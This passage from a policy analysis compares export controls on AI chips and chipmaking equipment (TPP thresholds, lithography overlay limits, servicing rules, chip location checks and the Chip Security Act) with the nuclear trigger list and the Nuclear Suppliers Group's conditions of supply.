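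The American government therefore rewrote the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removing link speed as a criterion. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its large die keeps its performance density below the threshold of 3.2. The H20 was weak at training models, but its very fast memory, which TPP does not measure, made it good at running them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences.

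The 2026 policy gives sellers less reason to repeat this. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it. The exporter must also show that the combined TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

The chips China can buy have changed a great deal since 2023, even though the list entry is nearly the same. The H200 has more than six times the performance score of the H20. Countries that agreed on a common list would still not have a common policy if each decided for itself which listed chips to license.

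### What a chip factory can check

A foundry may not know how fast the finished chip will be. Its contract may forbid it from studying the design file, and the Bureau points out that speed is hard to work out from the file. A dishonest customer can understate the chip's performance, or order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something more powerful. The Bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the TPP threshold.

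In January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything newer, the rule presumes that the chip belongs in part a and is meant for data centres. The company can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that the Bureau has approved or authorised states the chip's score.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
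- A packaging company that the Bureau has approved confirms the same.

A foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. Officials can check this information without guessing at a customer's plans, just as they can check the engineering certificate for reactor pumps on the Zangger list. The rules also create paperwork for ordinary designers. Since April 2026, unapproved designers have had to apply for approval to keep using the first route, and an authorisation granted after that date lapses 180 days after the application.

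### Scoring a lithography machine

American rules control every lithography machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes all EUV machines. For longer wavelengths they use two measurements. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), a Dutch regulation with the same test, calculates by the Rayleigh criterion with the constant fixed at 0.25:

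Minimum feature size = wavelength × 0.25 / numerical aperture

The limit covers machines that score 45 nanometres or less. The score is the wavelength of the light multiplied by a constant of 0.25 and divided by the machine's numerical aperture. An immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 scores about 36 nanometres. At that wavelength, a machine needs an aperture of about 1.07 to score 45, and a dry machine, which has air between lens and wafer, cannot reach 1. The formula therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, but it does not predict what a factory will achieve. If the constant were 0.35, the same immersion machine would score 50 and fall outside the limit.

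The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, where small misalignments add up. The American list puts machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less in entry 3B001, and those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres in entry 3B993.

ASML's NXT:2000i has an overlay of 1.4 nanometres, according to Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. With a feature size of about 36 nanometres, it falls under 3B001. It also needs a licence under Dutch rules. The Netherlands first controlled such machines alone, through the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), but the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records that the machines have since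 moved to the EU's common list.

| ASML machine | Overlay in nanometres | American entry | European control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 | 3B001 | EU list |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | 3B001 | EU list |
| NXT:1980i | Above 1.50, up to 2.40 | 3B993 | Dutch national list only |
| NXT:1950i | 3 | Neither | Neither |

The American and Dutch lists have differed on the NXT:1980i. American rules covered it from late 2023, but the Netherlands added it only in September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) explained that such machines could also help make advanced chips for military uses. The American and Dutch thresholds are now identical, but the United States requires licences mainly for China and other embargoed destinations, while the Netherlands requires them for any export outside the EU. The EU list stops at 1.50 nanometres,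 so another member state that made a similar machine would need its own national rule to control it.

Japan's list matters mainly for Nikon. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography tools, to any destination. Japan wrote those entries separately and isn't obliged to use the same overlay bands as other countries. A Nikon scanner could therefore need a licence under one country's definition but not under another's.

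### Parts, software and servicing

The American and Dutch lists also cover "specially designed" components and accessories for the machines on them. This test closely resembles the NPT's test for equipment, but it works better for parts than for whole products because officials can first identify the machine by its measurements and then ask whether someone made the part for it. A mirror that Zeiss polishes for an EUV machine clearly qualifies, while a standard vacuum pump probably doesn't. Entry 3B993 has no exemption for low-value shipments, so even a cheap spare part can need a licence.

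A factory could also buy an uncontrolled machine and upgrade it, so American rules cover hardware, software and technology that improve an immersion machine's resolution and bring its overlay within the limits. They also cover anything designed to raise a listed machine's output by more than 1 percent. The Dutch rule for hardware is almost the same, but applies at 1 percent or more. Since April 2025 the Netherlands has also controlled computational lithography software, which adjusts the pattern on the mask (the plate that carries the circuit design) to correct for distortions in printing. The American list also includes design software for multi-patterning.

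The lists differ more on servicing. The American entries cover software and technology for developing or producing the machines. The Dutch entries also cover their "use", which in EU export law includes installation, maintenance and repair, so a repair manual for a listed machine can need a Dutch licence. Since October 2022, the United States has instead controlled servicing by requiring licences for some support that American citizens and companies give to Chinese chipmaking. An American engineer may therefore need an American licence for work that a Dutch colleague could do under Dutch rules alone.

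Neither approach stops all maintenance of machines already in China. The bill before Congress would go much further, covering immersion machines and support for those already delivered, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Servicing is harder to put on a control list than a machine because it has no specification such as overlay or wavelength, and the same visit might fix a fault or improve the machine.

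### Would the nuclear test fit chips and tools?

The NPT covers uranium and plutonium regardless of their intended use, but it covers equipment and other materials only if they are "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work.

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge, which would make it equipment. But a chip fails the test for equipment, because Nvidia sells the same H200 to anyone who needs a lot of computation, whether for chatbots, drug research or weapons design. Entry 3A090 comes closest to a test of purpose in its exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres. But a data centre is not in itself a dangerous use, and a company can change its marketing without changing the chip.

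Chips fit the nuclear model better if a list treats them like fissile material. Governments could then define chips by a measurable property, total processing performance (TPP), much as they define uranium by its level of enrichment. They can also use TPP to measure quantity, as the 2026 limit on shipments to China does. But a TPP score that was exceptional in 2022 is ordinary a few years later, while 90 percent enriched uranium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1974. Small quantities of chips also matter less than small quantities of fissile material, since developing a leading AI model often takes thousands of chips.

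The most advanced chipmaking tools come much closer to passing the nuclear test. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, that EUV machine supports volume production of 5- and 3-nanometre logic chips and leading-edge memory. Chipmakers do not buy such machines to make chips for refrigerators. The NPT covers equipment for producing special fissionable material, whether or not the material is meant for bombs, so it covers an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel. Similarly, an EUV machine could meet a matching test for chipmaking even though most leading-edge chips go into phones and ordinary servers. That test would be whether a tool is especially designed to produce leading-edge chips.

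A trigger list on these lines could include:

- EUV lithography machines and their specially designed parts
- EUV masks, and the thin films called pellicles that protect them
- machines that coat wafers with photoresist made for EUV light

The American list already defines many of these items by their connection to EUV, so members would have little to argue about. Immersion machines as a class belong instead on a dual-use list with numerical limits, because factories also use them for older kinds of chip. Some etching tools share features with both groups. For example, the American list covers dry etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. That limit is numerical, but machines that meet it are used for a step in making the newest type of transistor, so few makers of older chips would need them.

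The short list would probably stay useful for years, because no other light source is close to replacing EUV. But that list would not cover chips or the immersion machines that matter most to China today. A joint list would therefore need both parts, and governments would have to revise the dual-use part far more often.

### Keeping up with new chips

Governments revised the nuclear trigger list about once every four years. In the 39 months after October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued seven more rules on AI chips, or one every five or six months. Some were minor, such as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), which mainly corrected the previous year's rule, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that clarified when licence requirements took effect. Another rule, on remote access to chips, followed in November 2026. A new generation of AI chips arrives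 every year or two, and the Bureau has issued rules more often than that, but it has not changed the basic thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) since 2023.

A larger group would find that pace difficult. The delay can vary widely, even for the Wassenaar Arrangement's general list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) put the members' December 2010 decisions into American rules in May 2011, about five months later. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) did the same for their December 2019 decisions in March 2021, about 15 months later. That rule revised 22 entries, including those for chipmaking equipment and shotguns. A group that dealt only with chips would at least have a shorter agenda.

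Even if governments met faster, they would still have to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. As software improves, developers can train a capable model with less computing power, so chips below the threshold become more useful to buyers the group wants to restrain, which is a reason to lower it. But if Chinese companies can make a chip of a certain speed themselves, refusing to sell them one achieves little, which is a reason to raise it. Engineers can measure both trends, but governments have to judge which matters more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that buyers can also combine many slower chips, and that export controls alone cannot detect this. A limit on performance density helps with this problem only for chips that are fast for their size.

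Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss the same problem for limits on training runs. They expect any fixed limit to go out of date soon and suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. They also propose lowering the limit if a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than the previous best. This test accounts for improvements in software but doesn't cover when to raise a limit.

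Members could also write future changes into the rule, as the Bureau did for foundries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Members would have to negotiate such a schedule only once. But a forecast of technology several years ahead can easily be wrong, and a member that benefits from the error could refuse to correct it.

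### Who would write a joint list

The EU's dual-use list is a working example of a common list for chipmaking tools. Member states have delegated technical amendments to the European Commission, which adopted the latest on 8 September 2025. It took effect quickly, on 15 November, but by then the Netherlands had controlled the most precise immersion lithography machines on its own for about two years. The Dutch government said it already controlled all but two of the products the amendment covered, and that it knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either of those two.

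In a chip group, the government whose companies make a machine could likewise control it first, and the others could then adopt the entry so that nobody could start selling a substitute. This would avoid a long negotiation during which buyers could stock up. The Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect the day after publication. The January 2025 extension gave companies until April to prepare, which also gave their customers more than two months to place orders. If a group debated a threshold for a year, customers would have much longer.

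Licensing doesn't have to take many staff, at least for tools. The Dutch government expected its September 2024 extension to bring nine licence applications at first and about five a year after that. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year from its January 2026 rule on chips. Setting the thresholds is harder. Whoever sets an overlay limit has to know which machines fall on each side of it, how much an upgrade could improve them and how many extra exposures a factory would tolerate.

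Most people with this knowledge work for ASML, Nikon or their customers. The Dutch government involved the companies when it prepared its rules, and a joint group would have to do the same. But a company benefits from a limit that leaves its best-selling machine uncontrolled, so governments would need their own engineers, probably a small permanent team covering lithography, etching and deposition, chip design, memory and packaging. The team would also need independent measurements. The American policy of 2026 requires an outside laboratory to test a sample from each shipment to China. That laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, a condition other members might not accept for a joint list.

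Each government could draft the entries it knows best. The United States would take chip design, the Netherlands and Japan lithography, and South Korea memory. Taiwan would advise on what a foundry can verify. The technical team could then propose numerical limits within principles the governments had agreed on, and each change would take effect unless a member objected within, say, 60 days. The Netherlands could still block a limit on immersion lithography machines, but it would have to object openly. West Germany seldom had to do that in the 1970s because France objected for both countries.

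## The conditions a buyer must meet

Suppliers can export items on the nuclear trigger list, but they should attach certain conditions to the sale. A buyer who accepts the conditions usually gets the goods. In its paper in the IAEA circular, the NSG says that "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception", and that almost all the licences its members have refused were for exports to states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Members also apply the conditions to one another, and since most of them are large importers of nuclear goods, they give the same assurances they ask of others.

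American chip controls began as a refusal to sell, at least to China. The US government now wants to sell chips to many other countries and track them afterwards, which is closer to the nuclear suppliers' approach.

### The terms of a nuclear sale

The conditions for trigger-list items are in Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The IAEA published a new edition on 21 April 2026, incorporating the previous three years of changes. Reitmann's May 2026 outline lists the same numbered paragraphs, on the same subjects, as the July 2023 text. Members do not always work from the same version. According to the group's *Guidelines* page, they can adopt changes when the group announces them each year or wait for the IAEA's three-yearly edition.

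The first condition is that the buyer's government must formally rule out, before a sale, any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device", according to the 2023 text from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A promise from the company buying the goods is not enough. The word "any" means that the condition also covers "peaceful" explosions like India's in 1974.

The second condition is physical protection against theft and unauthorised handling. The buyer's government is responsible for the guards and fences, but it has to agree with the supplier's government on how strong the protection should be. For each sale, the two governments also agree on who is responsible for the goods in transit.

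The buyer must also accept full-scope safeguards, which NSG members made a condition of supply in 1992, after France dropped its objection. It must have an agreement in force with the IAEA that covers all the source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities. If a country had built one reactor itself and imported another, inspectors under the older rule would have followed only the imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produced. The country could have run its power stations on imported uranium and saved its own for bombs. Under full-scope safeguards, it must declare the material at both reactors and at every fuel plant and store, and inspectors check all of them.

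Safeguards agreements mainly cover nuclear material, so a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium can escape routine inspection. A state can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information about the state's nuclear industry and access to undeclared sites. The requirement for full-scope safeguards applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises can buy listed goods without opening all their plants to inspectors.

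In 2005 the NSG agreed that the supplier and the buyer should work out checks of their own if the IAEA can no longer carry out its inspections. If the buyer refuses, it should return the goods, and anything derived from them, when the supplier asks.

If the first buyer passes the goods on, the next recipient must give the same assurances the buyer gave. This also applies when the buyer transfers listed items that it made in an imported plant or with imported technology. The original supplier must also consent to any retransfer of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants, of heavy water, or of material usable in weapons, and to any retransfer by a country that does not require full-scope safeguards from its customers. The Zangger Committee expects NPT parties that import listed goods to use the trigger list when deciding on re-exports.

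A buyer can pass all these tests and still be refused. Under a principle the NSG adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NSG says this covers "rare but important cases" in which NPT membership is not enough of a guarantee, as was the case with Iraq. The principle requires no proof, so a government could also use it to refuse a country it simply dislikes.

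The terms for dual-use items such as machine tools are less strict, and the IAEA is not expected to inspect every item. The buyer states how and where it will use the goods, and promises not to use them for nuclear explosives or for fuel production outside safeguards.

### Buying an enrichment plant

The strictest terms apply to enrichment and reprocessing plants. Their current version goes back to changes that the NSG's Dutch chair sent to the IAEA in July 2011 (IAEA, 2011). If a state with several power reactors asks an NSG member for a centrifuge plant to make its own fuel, the supplier should refuse under paragraph 6(a) unless the state meets all six criteria in the table.

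| Criterion | Where the request could fail |
|---|---|
| The state belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it | India fails here, despite its 2008 exemption from the full-scope rule |
| The IAEA has no serious safeguards case open against it | A report still before the IAEA's board is enough to block the sale |
| It follows the NSG guidelines and has told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls | The state has no working licensing system |
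| It has signed an agreement with the supplier's government on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and retransfer | The state wants safeguards to end when the contract does |
| It has promised the supplier to meet agreed standards of physical protection | The two governments cannot agree on the standard |
| It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the main safety conventions | The state has stayed out of the conventions |

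A state that meets all six conditions also needs full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. Until the protocol is in force, the state can rely on a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved. This alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants through a joint agency. A respectable buyer is most likely to fail at this step, because a country can meet all its NPT obligations without accepting an Additional Protocol.

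The supplier should then seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 percent, and should design the plant to make exceeding that limit as hard as practicable. The limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary reactor fuel, but a state that had stockpiled uranium enriched to 20 percent would already have done more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, and about 174 of those units go into reaching 20 percent. The limit is useful mainly because inspectors can easily recognise a breach.

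The last condition is meant to stop the buyer from copying an imported plant, whereas the rules of the 1970s put copies under safeguards. For established types of centrifuge, the supplier should avoid handing over the design and manufacturing technology, and should deliver the equipment in a form that the buyer cannot replicate. A state that only wants fuel can accept these terms, but a request from a state that wants to learn how to build centrifuges should fail. Partners in a joint enrichment company can still share the technology among themselves.

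Some of these terms are weaker than others. A supplier "should not authorise" the sale if the state does not meet all six criteria, but it only has to "seek" the 20 percent promise. Before deliveries begin, it should consult the other NSG members about the non-proliferation terms. It should also encourage the buyer to accept a multinational plant instead of a national one. Even if a state meets the criteria and is "eligible" for a plant, the supplier can still refuse under the 1994 principle.

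### What buyers get in return

Countries accept these conditions partly because Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as it keeps its promises not to spread or acquire weapons. Parties also agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The United States had offered a similar deal since 1953 under its Atoms for Peace programme, which gave countries reactors and fuel if they accepted checks on their use.

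The NSG's guidelines also set out what suppliers should do for buyers, though in weaker language. Suppliers should facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful use and encourage buyers to make the fullest use of the international fuel market. In 1995 the parties to the NPT endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply, so importers collectively accepted a rule the suppliers had written three years earlier.

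Importers still object to the special treatment of enrichment. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Неотъемлемое право развивать исследования, производство и использование ядерной энергии в мирных целях* (2025), a working paper for the NPT review conference, takes its title from the "inalienable right" in Article IV. If that right includes making one's own fuel, it is hard to reconcile with a rule against sharing centrifuge technology. Suppliers answer that a right to develop a technology does not oblige any particular supplier to sell it.

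The exchange is still a good one for most buyers. A power station with IAEA cameras produces as much electricity as one without, so a government that does not want a bomb gives up very little. Most buyers of AI chips are in a similar position, because a data centre can prove that its chips are still there without running any slower.

### A large order of AI chips

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips for a new data centre. The American government has no objection to the company but worries that the chips, or their computing power, will end up in China. The table applies the conditions for nuclear exports to this order.

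| Nuclear condition | Counterpart for the chips | Who could check | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explosive use | No use by armed forces or companies on an agreed list | An auditor with access to customer records | Serving a barred customer |
| Physical protection | Guards, access logs and protection against hackers | A security auditor | Hiding a theft or leaving a known weakness open |
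| Full-scope safeguards | A register of all the company's AI chips, whoever made them | An auditor with access to every site | An undeclared data centre, or chips missing without explanation |
| Retransfer consent | No resale, relocation or large-scale rental without consent | The chip designer, through location checks, and inspectors | Chips turning up elsewhere, or tampering with the checks |
| The 1994 principle | The exporting government may refuse on other evidence | That government, before the sale | None, since the buyer makes no promise |

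A promise about use would be the hardest to write, and even harder to check. "No nuclear explosive device" refers to a physical object, but the same chips can train a medical model and then a military one. Ansari reports that software which monitors power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in a cooperative data centre. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and it cannot show what a model is for. Meters built into the chips could count calculations more reliably, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. For now, a promise about who uses the chips is much easier to check than one about what they compute.

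The nuclear retransfer rules also need an addition, because a company in China can rent the chips over the internet without anyone moving them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the department's first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The nuclear equivalent would be requiring the Malaysian company to get consent before letting someone else use its reactor.

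The biggest change from present practice would be full-scope coverage, which requires a buyer to declare all its AI chips, whoever sold them. If inspectors track only one exporter's chips, a company can use those for ordinary customers and keep untracked chips, perhaps from Huawei, for barred customers. Before 1992, countries could make the same substitution with uranium, using imports in civilian reactors and keeping their own supply for weapons. A group of suppliers could close this gap by making full-scope coverage a condition of sale, but it would be asking buyers to let inspectors examine equipment that its members had not sold.

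### Checking the buyer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. Exporters can do some of this checking before the sale by searching company records for hidden owners and asking whether the order fits the customer's business. These checks may stop a front company, but they can't show what a buyer who seems honest will do a year later.

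Recent cases show what could go wrong at this stage. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through universities, trans-shipment in Southeast Asia and the owners behind a chip importer worth $4.6 billion. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Such trackers can help police convict a smuggler, but they cannot be a condition that a buyer agrees to, because the buyer does not know about them.

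The American government has also tried to make sales conditional on later checks. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* describes a 2025 scheme under which approved foreign data centres had to be able to show that their chips had not left the country. The scheme was part of a worldwide licensing rule, which Washington decided in May that year not to enforce, so buyers had much less reason to apply. The paper also proposes giving companies better access to allied and neutral markets if their chips have stronger security features. It would exclude China and Russia, where it suggests owners might get round those features.

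### Finding out where a chip is

The most developed method of checking a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

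Maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply to its request within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which is closer than the Chinese mainland. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if someone extracts its key and puts it in another device.

In practice, this method of verifying a chip's location is fairly coarse. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell one warehouse from the next. The method also doesn't work while a chip is in a crate, which is when a smuggler is most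 likely to move it.

Nvidia has begun to make such checks a condition of doing business. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors and uses both data from the servers and the delay in their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin. It will also send inspectors to customers' sites, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

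That announcement weakens the industry's case against compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia now has a working system for willing customers, but that does not show whether the system would hold up against a determined smuggler. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that compulsory tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

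CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is cautiously in favour. It concludes that timed replies, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases, would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but warns that people have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. It recommends that one body know where every chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner, and that an independent company run the servers. The second recommendation seems particularly sensible because Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking.

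### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make these voluntary checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act was not yet law on 5 December.

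The fullest account of how it might work is the version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which a Republican congressman offered for the defence bill in June. Within a year of the act's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds:

- periodic audits at the buyer's site
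- regular statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it still controls all its chips
- timed replies to a trusted server

The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, a first step toward the kind of accounts the IAEA keeps for uranium. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, much as the nuclear powers are exempt from full-scope safeguards. The department could not use the act to demand a kill switch or changes to the hardware.

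Under the amendment, companies might have to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but they would first get a reasonable time to fix the fault. A failed check alone is weak evidence of a breach, because chips break down and operators switch them off. Evidence that someone had tried to disable the check or fake its result would also go to the department, and would be much more serious.

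The three mechanisms differ a good deal in strength, and the department could choose the weakest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, notes that the bill's audits need only be "periodic". A buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The department could fix this in its regulations. Cost should not be an obstacle, since CBO (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the government to spend about $12 million on the act over the period it examined.

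The amendment also contains a small version of the Article IV exchange. It would require the Commerce Department to report on whether it could relax export rules for some countries if the chips carried security mechanisms. Relaxed rules would give buyers a reason to want those mechanisms. But as drafted, this is only a request for recommendations, and a government planning a large data centre would want a firmer promise.

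### Agreements between governments

In the nuclear trade, the buyer's government makes the main promises, whereas in the chip trade the buyer is usually a company and most assurances come from companies. Hoefer wrote in May 2025 that the United States was entering an era of "transactional, bilateral" diplomacy over AI chips, and such deals could provide some of the missing government assurances. A government can guarantee inspectors entry to a data centre, share customs records and prosecute smugglers, none of which a cloud company can promise, but a signed agreement would still not show where the chips are.

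| Measure | What it can establish | What it cannot | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the buyer before sale | Who owns the company and whether the order makes sense | What happens after delivery | In use |
| Timed replies | That a working chip is within a certain distance | Who is using it, and for what | In use for some Nvidia customers |
| Inspections on site | That the chips are present and the site is secure | What the chips did last month | Nvidia plans them; the Chip Security Act would allow the government to require them |
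| Data-centre security terms | That the operator has protected chips and models to an agreed standard | That no theft has taken place | Proposed as a condition for easier access |
| Agreements between governments | Who must admit inspectors and punish smugglers | Where any particular chip is | Bilateral deals only |

### Whether suppliers could inspect for themselves

The IAEA makes most of the nuclear conditions credible. A supplier can sell a reactor to a country it does not fully trust because the agency will keep checking. No such body exists for chips. As Ansari points out, export controls assume that officials can confirm how a buyer uses the goods and detect diversion through other countries, but the controls themselves provide neither ability. On this view, a chip group could only refuse a sale or approve it without a way to verify use, so its list would in effect only specify what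 not to sell.

Suppliers could write inspections into the contract, and the nuclear trade offers precedents. Some early Atoms for Peace agreements relied on checks by the supplier, and under a 2005 NSG rule, suppliers would have to arrange their own checks if the IAEA could not continue its work. For chips, the contract could give an independent auditor the right to visit at short notice and require the buyer to answer location checks.

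Such inspections need not be very expensive. Suppose the Malaysian company has secretly sold 1,000 of its 20,000 chips. An inspector who picks 59 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, since the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5 percent. The inspector would need to check about 300 to detect the sale of only 200 chips with the same confidence. The inspector would have to verify each chip using its secret key, because a smuggler could leave empty cases in the racks.

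Finding the inspectors would be harder. Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and held back by outdated technology, even though the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for it in the 2027 budget. Avellar suggests using private auditors accredited by the Bureau, but no such scheme exists yet. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, though an operator could stage them or fake the pictures with AI.

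The contract would also need a penalty that would deter the buyer. Requiring the buyer to return the goods, as the nuclear rule does, would be of limited use because the chips might be a generation out of date by the time they came back. Losing the next order would hurt more, because a cloud company that cheated could soon be renting out chips that few customers wanted. This threat would work only if other suppliers also refused to sell to the company.

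Inspection by contract therefore addresses much of the objection when the buyer is a company in a friendly country and the concern is smuggling. Inspectors can confirm that the buyer still has the chips, but they cannot yet determine what the chips are computing, and they can check only the chips that the supplier sold. This arrangement resembles the safeguards on individual reactors that nuclear suppliers used before 1992.

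Inspection does much less for sales to China. American officials would doubt anything they could not see for themselves, and Beijing would be unlikely to let American auditors into its data centres at short notice. Washington's January 2026 conditions for China include a laboratory test of the chips before they leave, which does not require access to the data centres but cannot show how the chips are used. For China, a chip list would still serve mainly as a basis for refusing sales. A group that wanted to offer other buyers a fair exchange would need to keep its policy for them separate from its policy for China, so that a Malaysian company that accepted the inspections could count on getting its chips.

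## How nuclear suppliers coordinate licences and handle breaches

An exporter applies for a licence to its own government, not to the NSG, and the government decides under its own law. The NSG's guidelines affect the decision only if each member writes them into its law and its officials interpret them in much the same way as other members' officials do.

### From guideline to licence

When the Zangger Committee's members accepted its memoranda, they exchanged notes declaring that each would apply them through its own export laws, according to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book. NSG members make a similar political commitment, and under the guidelines they should have licensing rules, enforcement and penalties. A British company that ships a listed pump without a licence therefore breaks British law rather than an NSG rule.

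Britain's control list (UK government, 2025) uses code letters to mark entries that come from international groups, including N for the NSG's dual-use list and T for its trigger list. A change agreed at an NSG meeting does not bind British exporters until the government amends this list, and other members must likewise amend their own. GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, criticised the NSG and similar groups for lacking information on when and how their members put agreed controls into effect.

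Governments also divide licensing work differently. In Britain, the export licensing office (ECJU) and a non-proliferation unit in the energy department jointly assess applications to export trigger-list goods. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, while the Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear technology. An American firm that exports a reactor pump and the drawings for making it may have to deal with both agencies.

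For dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists factors that officials should take into account. They include:

- whether the goods suit the stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer
- whether the buyer has taken part in secret or illegal purchasing
- whether a government has refused the buyer before, or the buyer has diverted earlier goods
- whether the buyer's country has export controls that would stop the goods from being passed on

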